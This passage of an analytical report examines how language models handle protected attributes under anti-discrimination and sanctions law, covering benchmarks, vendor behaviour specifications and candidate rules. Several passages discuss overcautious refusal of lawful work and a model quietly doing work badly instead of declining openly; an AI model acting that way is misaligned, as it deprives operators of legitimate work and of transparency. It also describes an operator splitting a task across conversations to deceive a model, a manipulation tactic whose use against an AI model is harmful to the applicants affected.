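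Replacing the model's first step with the correct label raised the average share of correct answers on affirmative action from 55% to 77%, so the main obstacle there was deciding whether a difference matters. On the first two sets, even the wrong label made little difference to most models. Better judgement in the first step would therefore help with only some questions.

The study also examined neuron activity in seven of the models. For each affirmative-action question, the researchers supplied the correct label, then the opposite one, and recorded which artificial neurons reacted most. Switching off 100 of these neurons in each layer lowered the relevant score by 14 percentage points where a distinction was due and by 20 where it was not. Switching off random neurons lowered it by less than 2 points. When the models answered directly, the neurons linked to equal treatment were usually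 more active than those linked to different treatment. This fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers found the neurons by changing a single word in the prompt, and some may respond to the word more than to the principle.

Another experiment also suggests a problem with the first step. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Llama-3-8B only whether a question called for recognising group differences. It answered yes for 88.6% of the prompts, although only about half warranted it, and got 11.3% of the equal-treatment cases right. Yet the same model often picks "no difference" when it has to answer the questions themselves. It seems to treat any mention of two groups as a sign that the difference is relevant, without connecting that judgement to its answer.

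Pan and colleagues retrained the model on explanations from a stronger one. Accuracy on equal-treatment cases rose to 72.6%, while accuracy on cases where groups should be treated differently stayed at about 65%. After this first round of training, some explanations became more harmful even as the answers improved, which a test of yes-or-no answers would miss. In an illustration from the paper, the model correctly answers that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics for a post in religious education, but adds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A further round of training on safer explanations removed most such cases. A prejudiced explanation for a lawful decision would be a serious problem for a bank or an employer that has to give reasons for its decisions.

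### Distinctions nobody asked for

Models that overlook a required distinction can also invent one. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as assistants to US mortgage lenders, who check an applicant's bank statements against the loan application. It inserted a deposit described as "ACH CREDIT" followed by a person's name, and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". ACH is the American network for transfers between bank accounts, so only the name in the description could suggest a foreign sender.

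The models labelled the deposit as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the name was English and in 74.0% when it was not. The rate was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Writing the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced their rate to 52.9%.

The two models flagged different groups of names, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names when they were written in their original script, but none when they were written in Latin letters. It flagged no Spanish or French names. It apparently reacted to the script, which is unusual on an American bank statement and so may be some evidence of a foreign sender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name in either script, 95% of the Spanish and French names, and 40% of the English ones. A lender who switched from one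 model to the other would change which applicants have to explain their deposits, probably without knowing it.

The test has weaknesses. It used only ten names per language, and the words "could be" may lead a model to include doubtful cases, although the test used the same words for the English names. Also, unlike ING's software, the models did not compare the names with a sanctions list.

Toles and colleagues reduced the gap by having the model state its assumptions and rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5. The software then kept only the transactions rated 5. The average gap between English and other names fell from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 it fell to zero, because the model no longer flagged any of the names. The experiment did not include deposits that really came from abroad, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. A lender with a legal duty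 to find such deposits would need to know how many the stricter setting misses.

Removing nationality from the text would not prevent such distinctions. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra et al., 2025) replaced nationalities with typical first names in questions that can elicit national stereotypes. One question asks which of two homes is hard to sell because it smells, and the text doesn't reveal the answer. When names such as Santhosh and Hussein replaced "Indian" and "Iraqi", GPT-4o's error rate on questions of this kind fell to 68% of its original level. The names therefore worked as proxies for nationality, at least in this older model.

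### An audit of country names

Country names can have a similar effect. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences with enough information to determine the correct label, whichever country they name. In one sentence, a country circulates an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification, so the label should be "not credible". The researchers then swapped the country names and recorded how the model's probabilities for the labels changed.

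Each country gets a score for each sentence:

- Score = (the country's result − the average for all countries) ÷ the standard deviation across countries

A positive score means the name pushed the model towards a favourable label. The country's score for each task is the average over about 1,000 sentences. The full audit also covered politicians and companies, and produced 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, three languages and four forms of prompt.

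Western industrialised countries averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Sweden had the highest score, +0.62, and North Korea the lowest, −1.26. Prompts in Russian and Chinese produced smaller deviations than English ones but the same general pattern. A single overall score can mislead, since Israel scored above average on three tasks but far below average (−0.43) on judging whether a sentence described a breach of international law.

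The scores do not measure how often a model got a label wrong. Suppose a model gives "not credible" an average probability of 99% across countries, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the probability for Sweden is 98%, Sweden scores +1, even though the model would choose the correct label for every country. Elbouanani and colleagues caution that some of the differences may reflect knowledge of the world more than unfairness, but the sentence already determined the correct label, so that knowledge should not have affected the model's answer. The audit covers only models with downloadable weights, and only classification tasks.

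The models favoured rich countries, but a rich country such as Monaco can be on the EU's high-risk list. A bank that used such a model to estimate country risk might favour rich countries when no law requires it, and underestimate the risk of one that is on the list.

### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks in which half the questions call for treating groups differently make wrong distinctions look rarer than they would be in practice. Suppose a model draws a distinction in 90% of the cases that call for one and in 10% of the cases that don't. On such a benchmark, 90% of its distinctions are correct. If an insurer gives it 10,000 cases, of which only 100 call for a distinction, it draws 90 correct distinctions and 990 wrong ones.

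The legal questions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark test a model's recall of US law as it stood at the end of 2024. Someone using a model for regulated work would more likely give it the current provision to apply. Toles and colleagues came close to testing this when they let the models search the official guide for mortgages sold to Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, probably because the guide deals mostly with procedure rather than doubtful transactions. In an earlier experiment, *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose the better of two applicants 10,000 times. The prompt included country of origin among the applicants' details but no immigration statute. They found nationality biases, but the experiment cannot show whether a statute would have limited them.

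Newer tests come closer to the law but remain narrow. *HireWatch* (2026) contains 200 job-interview questions based on US federal statutes, regulations and guidance, and 50 of the questions are unlawful to ask. Its experts sometimes disagreed about whether a question is itself unlawful or only evidence of intent to discriminate. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests whether models distinguish how employers treat groups from how employers should treat them. Its candidates are equally qualified and equal treatment is the target, so a model that always ignored group membership would do well on the part about how employers should treat groups.

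Conflicts between jurisdictions are harder to find in benchmarks. The *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), which measures whether models reveal personal details unnecessarily, acknowledges that protected attributes differ by place and context, but does not judge whether an answer breaks the law. A question about using sex to set car insurance prices would test this, because the rules differ between Europe and America and between American states, so a model that gives the same answer everywhere will be wrong in some places.

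The EU's cap on Russian deposits would be a good test of whether a model can apply a provision that names a protected attribute. The prompt would contain the text of the cap and descriptions of three customers of a Dutch bank, each with €120,000 in deposits there: a Russian national without a European residence permit, a Russian national with a valid Dutch one, and a Dutch citizen born in Moscow with a Russian name. The cap applies only to the first, so a model that ignores nationality would wrongly let that customer deposit more. If the model instead applied the cap to anyone with a link to Russia, it would also block the other two.

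## What rule to give a general-purpose AI

The US prison service's reoffending score serves one purpose. Its developers know which statute requires it, whom it will rate and how officials will use the rating, and researchers can check it against the records of tens of thousands of people. A general-purpose language model has none of these advantages. The same model may rank job applicants in Ohio and price car insurance in Germany, and nobody can write it a separate rule for every statute.

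The model often cannot tell which law applies. For example, a request for an insurance quote may not mention where the driver lives. The model also relies on facts from the businesses that buy access to it from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These businesses write standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts. A business can misread the law, as the aerospace employers did with export controls, or lie about it. A job applicant whose CV the model reads is not part of the conversation, so they cannot correct anything.

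A general-purpose AI's mistakes also spread further than one person's. A personnel officer who wrongly believes that a job requires US citizenship harms the applicants to one company, but a model that makes the same mistake could repeat it for every employer that consults it.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* calls the businesses that build on Claude operators, and asks Claude to treat them like a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For instance, an airline may forbid its chatbot to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take the answer as advice about delays. Operators get less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises, and none for instructions to behave illegally.

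Anthropic says Claude should never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users", whatever the operator wants, and gives illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics as an example. This covers a woman who asks a bank's chatbot for a loan, because she is a user. But when a personnel officer uploads 300 CVs, the officer is the user and the applicants are third parties, so the explicit ban on discrimination does not cover them. Claude should still consider their interests, and should not follow operator instructions that would do third parties significant harm.

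The word "illegal" leaves a second gap. The constitution has no rule for cases where a law requires different treatment, or where an operator wrongly claims that the law requires it.

Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. The values it lists for Claude to weigh, "in no particular order", include the rule of law and the equal and fair treatment of all individuals, which conflict when a law treats Russian depositors differently. The constitution accepts that clear rules work better when errors are severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last condition fits false claims about the law well, because operators have a motive to make them and Claude often cannot check them. The constitution's seven absolute prohibitions, which cover matters such as weapons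 of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, do not mention discrimination. That is sensible, because an absolute ban on discrimination would leave no room for laws such as the EU's deposit cap.

Anthropic writes more specific guidelines for specialised areas and could fill the gap with one. It publishes some and uses others mainly in training, so an outsider cannot tell whether Claude already has one on legal mandates.

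### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (Anthropic's "operators") direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one takes precedence.

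Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. In the bank case these norms conflict, because a compliance officer learns to ask more questions about a risky payment, while an equality body wants the bank to ask fewer.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as Mowshowitz reproduces it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicitly required the assistant to comply with applicable laws and barred it from producing illegal content or taking illegal actions. A separate rule on protected groups dealt with hateful content, which a hiring filter does not contain. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), included protecting OpenAI from legal harm among the company's goals. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that such goals are the company's own. It wants its models to follow the chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result, rather than pursue humanity's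 benefit independently.

A chain of command ranks instructions by who gave them, but a claim about the law is true or false regardless of who makes it. When an employer writes "Remove everyone who is not a US citizen, because export law requires it", the employer may be entitled to give the order and still be wrong about export law. A model that defers to the claim as it does to the order will sometimes enforce laws that do not exist.

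Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. On legal mandates, an employer who cites a real regulation but overstates it would be a harder and more useful example than one who wants to reject all Muslims.

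### Research on law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their argument, which draws on the law governing people who act on someone else's behalf:

1. A human agent has to obey the law whatever the employer orders.
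2. This duty stops employers from profiting by getting someone else to do harm.
3. AI agents increasingly do the same work.
4. So they should refuse illegal orders too, or employers could escape the law by replacing staff with software.

This is a good reason for a model to refuse the citizenship filter. It helps less when two laws conflict, and it doesn't help when the law permits but doesn't require the use of an attribute, because both using and ignoring the attribute are legal.

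*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may fit software badly. An act that is harmless when one person does it may do damage at the speed and scale of AI, and many laws depend on human concepts such as intent. The 2026 federal credit rule, for example, bans a neutral criterion only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy. If a model marks deposits as suspicious because of foreign-sounding names, perhaps nobody intended that. A model required only to obey that rule might then not have to stop, even though applicants would still have to explain their deposits.

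*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) addresses the prior question of whether, and why, AI agents should obey the law. It quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines are "embodiments of law". That describes ordinary software quite well. For example, a program that waives the ETIAS fee for everyone under 18 does exactly what the regulation prescribes. But a language model has to work out each time what the regulation prescribes, and can get it wrong.

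### Five rules and four requests

The following requests, all invented, show how simple rules would work in practice.

- **Bank review.** A Dutch bank tells the model to flag every Russian national, citing both the EU's deposit cap and money-laundering law. The cap does depend on nationality, with exceptions for residence permits and EU citizenship. Money-laundering law makes the bank consider where money goes, but does not require it to add risk points for a passport.
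- **Insurance quote.** An insurer wants a car premium for a 22-year-old woman and does not mention where she lives. EU law forbids using her sex, while most US states allow it.
- **Reoffending report.** A US federal prison wants a PATTERN rating for the 24-year-old woman in the earlier example. The law requires a rating, and the official tool has separate scales for men and women.
- **Hiring filter.** The drone maker in Ohio wants to remove all applicants who are not US citizens and says that export law requires it, which is false.

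The table shows what each rule would do.

| Rule | Bank review | Insurance quote | Reoffending report | Hiring filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a protected attribute | Misses depositors over the cap | Ignores her sex, but also her age | Cannot produce the official rating | Refuses, correctly |
| Do whatever local law says | Correct if the model knows both laws | Has to ask where she lives | Uses the women's scale | Correct only if the model knows export law |
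| Use it only on a named legal basis, for that purpose | Uses nationality for the cap alone | Ignores her sex unless the insurer names a law that allows it | Uses the women's scale for this rating alone | Refuses if the model checks the law |
| Use conduct, not the trait | Scores payments to Russia, but misses the cap | Uses mileage and driving record | Counts her record, but cannot produce the official rating | Ranks applicants by skills and experience |
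| Hand the decision to a person | Staff apply the cap | Staff price every quote | A case worker picks the scale | The employer who misread the law decides |

### Never using a protected attribute

An absolute rule is easy to check, and an operator cannot get around it by citing a made-up statute. Under such a rule, the model reaches the right answer in the hiring case without knowing any export law. Askell and Carlsmith likewise say that clear rules are predictable and hard to manipulate.

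The rule fails wherever a law requires the use of the attribute. A bank that relied on the model would accept deposits that EU law forbids. Age accounts for 30 of the prisoner's 31 points on the women's scale, and the model could not choose a scale without her sex.

The rule would also block attempts to find and repair discrimination, because corrections like those made to insurance prices and kidney waiting times depend on knowing the attribute. Proxies for the attribute would still influence decisions.

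Askell and Carlsmith describe another risk of rigid rules. If Claude always recommended professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, they think it might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. A model that learned to avoid protected attributes whatever the consequences could develop the same priority. They present this as their current understanding of how training generalises, so it is more a reason for caution than a finding about discrimination.

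### Doing whatever local law says

Unlike a company that trains models, a legislature can claim the authority to settle disagreements about fairness. Requiring a model to follow local law also treats it much like a human employee, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend.

But the model needs accurate information about the law. Russia has been on the EU's money-laundering list since January 2026, so a model whose training data ended in 2025 would have an outdated list. A search can fix that, but not uncertainty about what the law requires. For example, whether an American lender has to justify a criterion with unequal effects is disputed among lawyers, and currently depends on the state, the regulator and perhaps the judge.

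The rule also doesn't determine what the model should do when the law permits a practice without requiring it. If the woman lives in a US state that allows sex-based premiums, the model can quote either price and still follow local law. In practice it would quote whichever price the insurer wanted, so the rule would amount to obeying the operator.

Unjust mandates are the most serious problem. A model applying Louisiana's 1890 railway law would have separated passengers by race more reliably than conductors did. Askell and Carlsmith point out that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. They want Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to cooperate. They are writing about the abuse of power in general, but their reasoning also applies to segregation, which needed the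 cooperation of clerks and conductors.

If a model refuses to apply any law that its developer considers unfair, a private company gains a veto over legislation in every country where people use the model. The legal age limit for airline pilots may be five years too low, but correcting it is a job for Congress. Refusal is easier to defend when the law violates a basic right and the model declines openly, so that the operator can object or turn to someone else. If the model quietly did the work badly, the operator wouldn't have that choice.

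### Requiring a named legal basis

Asking for the provision lets somebody check the claim that "the law requires it." The drone maker would have to cite the export regulations, which restrict access to technical drawings and contain no hiring requirements. The limit on purpose matters just as much, because it means the bank may use nationality to apply the deposit cap but cannot then use it in a money-laundering score. If a customer complains, the bank can also show her which law it applied.

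An operator can still cite a real provision that does not support the claim, or paste in a made-up one. Suppose operators claim a legal requirement in 1,000 requests and 100 of the claims are false. A model that accepts every claim makes 100 mistakes. Suppose that requiring operators to cite the provision exposes 80 of the false claims but leads the model to reject 45 of the 900 true ones. The model then makes 65 mistakes, accepting 20 false claims and rejecting 45 true ones.

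Rejecting a true claim is also easier to correct than accepting a false one. The bank knows at once that the model has rejected its claim and can send better documentation, whereas an applicant screened out on a false claim will probably never find out why. But even a short delay could be expensive in an urgent sanctions check, so banks would need to settle the legal basis with the model before they start processing payments.

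The rule needs careful wording to cover laws that don't name the attribute. The First Step Act, for example, requires a risk rating but does not mention sex, which enters through the Attorney General's official tool. If a statute had to name the attribute to count as a legal basis, the model could not use the women's scale. Small firms without lawyers may not know which provision applies to them, although the model could help them look for it. An unjust law can also satisfy the rule if it is explicit, as Louisiana's statute was.

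### Counting conduct but not the trait

This rule takes the least legal knowledge to apply. It also gives people some control over how the model treats them, because they can change what they do but not where they were born. DNB made the same distinction when it allowed extra checks on payments to Senegal but not on customers merely because they were Senegalese.

Judging people by their conduct instead does not work when the relevant fact is not conduct. The deposit cap depends on nationality and residence status. Whether an engineer needs an export licence depends on her immigration status, however careful she is with drawings. It also does not work for a 22-year-old who passed her driving test last week. She has no driving record, so the insurer would have little to go on except her expected mileage and her car.

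Conduct can also be a strong proxy for a protected trait. In the hypothetical Senegal example, checks based on payments still fell mostly on customers of Senegalese descent. The rule is most useful as a default when the law names no trait and lets the decision-maker choose among several factors.

### Handing the decision to a person

A person can answer a customer's questions and take responsibility, and lawmakers also favor human review. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation requires meaningful human involvement before a bank refuses a customer based on an automated process, and Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions provide for meaningful human review.

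But the person at the drone maker is the one who misread export law. The model also cannot avoid the choice by leaving the decision to a reviewer. The reviewer will probably give some weight to the customer's nationality if the model's summary of a file begins with it, but cannot apply the deposit cap if the summary leaves it out.

Human review is also expensive. An insurer that issues 10,000 quotes a day and spends three minutes checking each one needs 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 full-time employees. It would be tempted to hire ten and let them approve almost everything. Askell and Carlsmith insist that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and holding a routine quote for two days to get a signature is unhelpful. Human review makes more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account, and for legal questions that the model cannot resolve.

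### A sample rule and where it fails

No single candidate handles all four requests well, but a combination could. A short version might read:

1. Leave protected attributes out of decisions about people unless a law that governs the decision, or an official tool prescribed under such a law, requires them.
2. If an operator claims such a requirement, identify the provision and check that it covers this decision. Use the attribute for that purpose only, and apply the exceptions too.
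3. If the law permits the attribute but does not require it, tell the operator that it is optional. Use it only if the operator confirms the choice and explains why other information is not enough.
4. Where the law leaves the choice of factors open, prefer conduct to traits.
5. If the legal position remains unclear, do the rest of the task without the attribute and refer the open question to a person with the authority to answer it.
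6. Openly refuse to apply a law that denies people a basic right because of a protected attribute.
7. These limits do not prevent anyone from using the attribute to test whether decisions disadvantage a group.

Under this rule, the bank's model would apply the cap to Russian nationals without an exception and consider the destination of payments in its money-laundering review. The insurer's model would ask where the woman lives and leave her sex out if it got no answer. The prison would get a rating on the women's scale. The drone maker would get a ranking of all its applicants and advice to check access to drawings separately.

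The rule still fails in several situations. For example, it requires the bank's model to consider the country of a payment but cannot determine how much weight the country should get, which money-laundering law leaves open.

A dishonest operator can also split the task between two conversations. In the first, the drone maker could ask for each applicant's citizenship, supposedly for later access checks, and mark the noncitizens' files "ineligible". In the second, it would ask the model to rank only the eligible candidates. Neither request looks unlawful on its own. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude often has limited context and may be the target of deliberate deception, and a better-worded rule would not let the model see the other conversation.

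An instruction also governs only a model's use of attributes it recognises. The models in the mortgage experiment flagged deposits because of the senders' names, although nobody had asked them to consider ethnicity. A developer would have to find such effects by testing, for instance by changing the names and comparing the answers.

The exception for basic rights is the hardest part to apply. It clearly covers Louisiana's railway law, but it is less clear whether it covers sex-based insurance prices. Advocate General Kokott considered them incompatible with a fundamental right, while most American states permit them for car insurance. If a developer adopted her view, its model would refuse lawful work in Ohio. If the developer rejected it, the model would help an insurer there charge men and women differently. The developer has to take a position and should publish it so that operators and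 the people affected can object.

### Whether state laws force models to alter truthful outputs

A rule that tells models to obey the law assumes that the law does not make them give false answers. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump argued that Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination might do exactly that, because a model might have to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the argument has to persuade a court or Congress:

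1. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers.
2. A business deceives them if its model reports something other than the model's best estimate.
3. State bans on algorithmic discrimination force developers to change estimates that differ between groups.
4. So these bans require deception, and federal law overrides them.

The third premise conflates estimates with decisions. Suppose a lender's model correctly estimates that 10% of one group and 14% of another will default. A law requiring the model to report 12% for both would make both estimates false. A law requiring the lender to accept everyone whose risk is below 15% would change only who gets a loan. Similarly, European insurers charge men and women the same premium but still use sex to calculate reserves. The equal premiums don't misstate what each customer will cost, because a premium is an offer rather than an estimate.

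Some corrections make an output more accurate. For example, PATTERN's general scale overestimated Black men's risk, so correcting it would bring their scores closer to the recorded rates. The 2024 act also defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so a difference between groups did not automatically violate it.

The danger raised in the argument is real, because a developer that fears a penalty may find it easiest to tell its model to treat all groups as identical. In Wang and colleagues' tests, instructions to be fair made models miss real group differences. No statute had required those instructions, so the result is evidence of what over-compliance could do, not of what Colorado required.

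Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026), but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in April 2026 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) dates its repeal and replacement by SB 26-189 to 14 May. The new act is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). PYMNTS describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology itself to its real-world outcomes. That shift makes it harder to argue that Colorado dictates what a model reports, although a nervous developer might still adjust the model's estimates to improve the outcomes.

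The CFPB has meanwhile dropped its effects test for lending, which changes the federal credit rule but does not repeal any state law.

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the new act on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the promise does not bind him and leaves those terms undefined. Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* that technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws.

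Mills wrote in October that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's lawsuit, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance date. A lender in Denver that relies on the pause may have to arrange human reviews at short notice.
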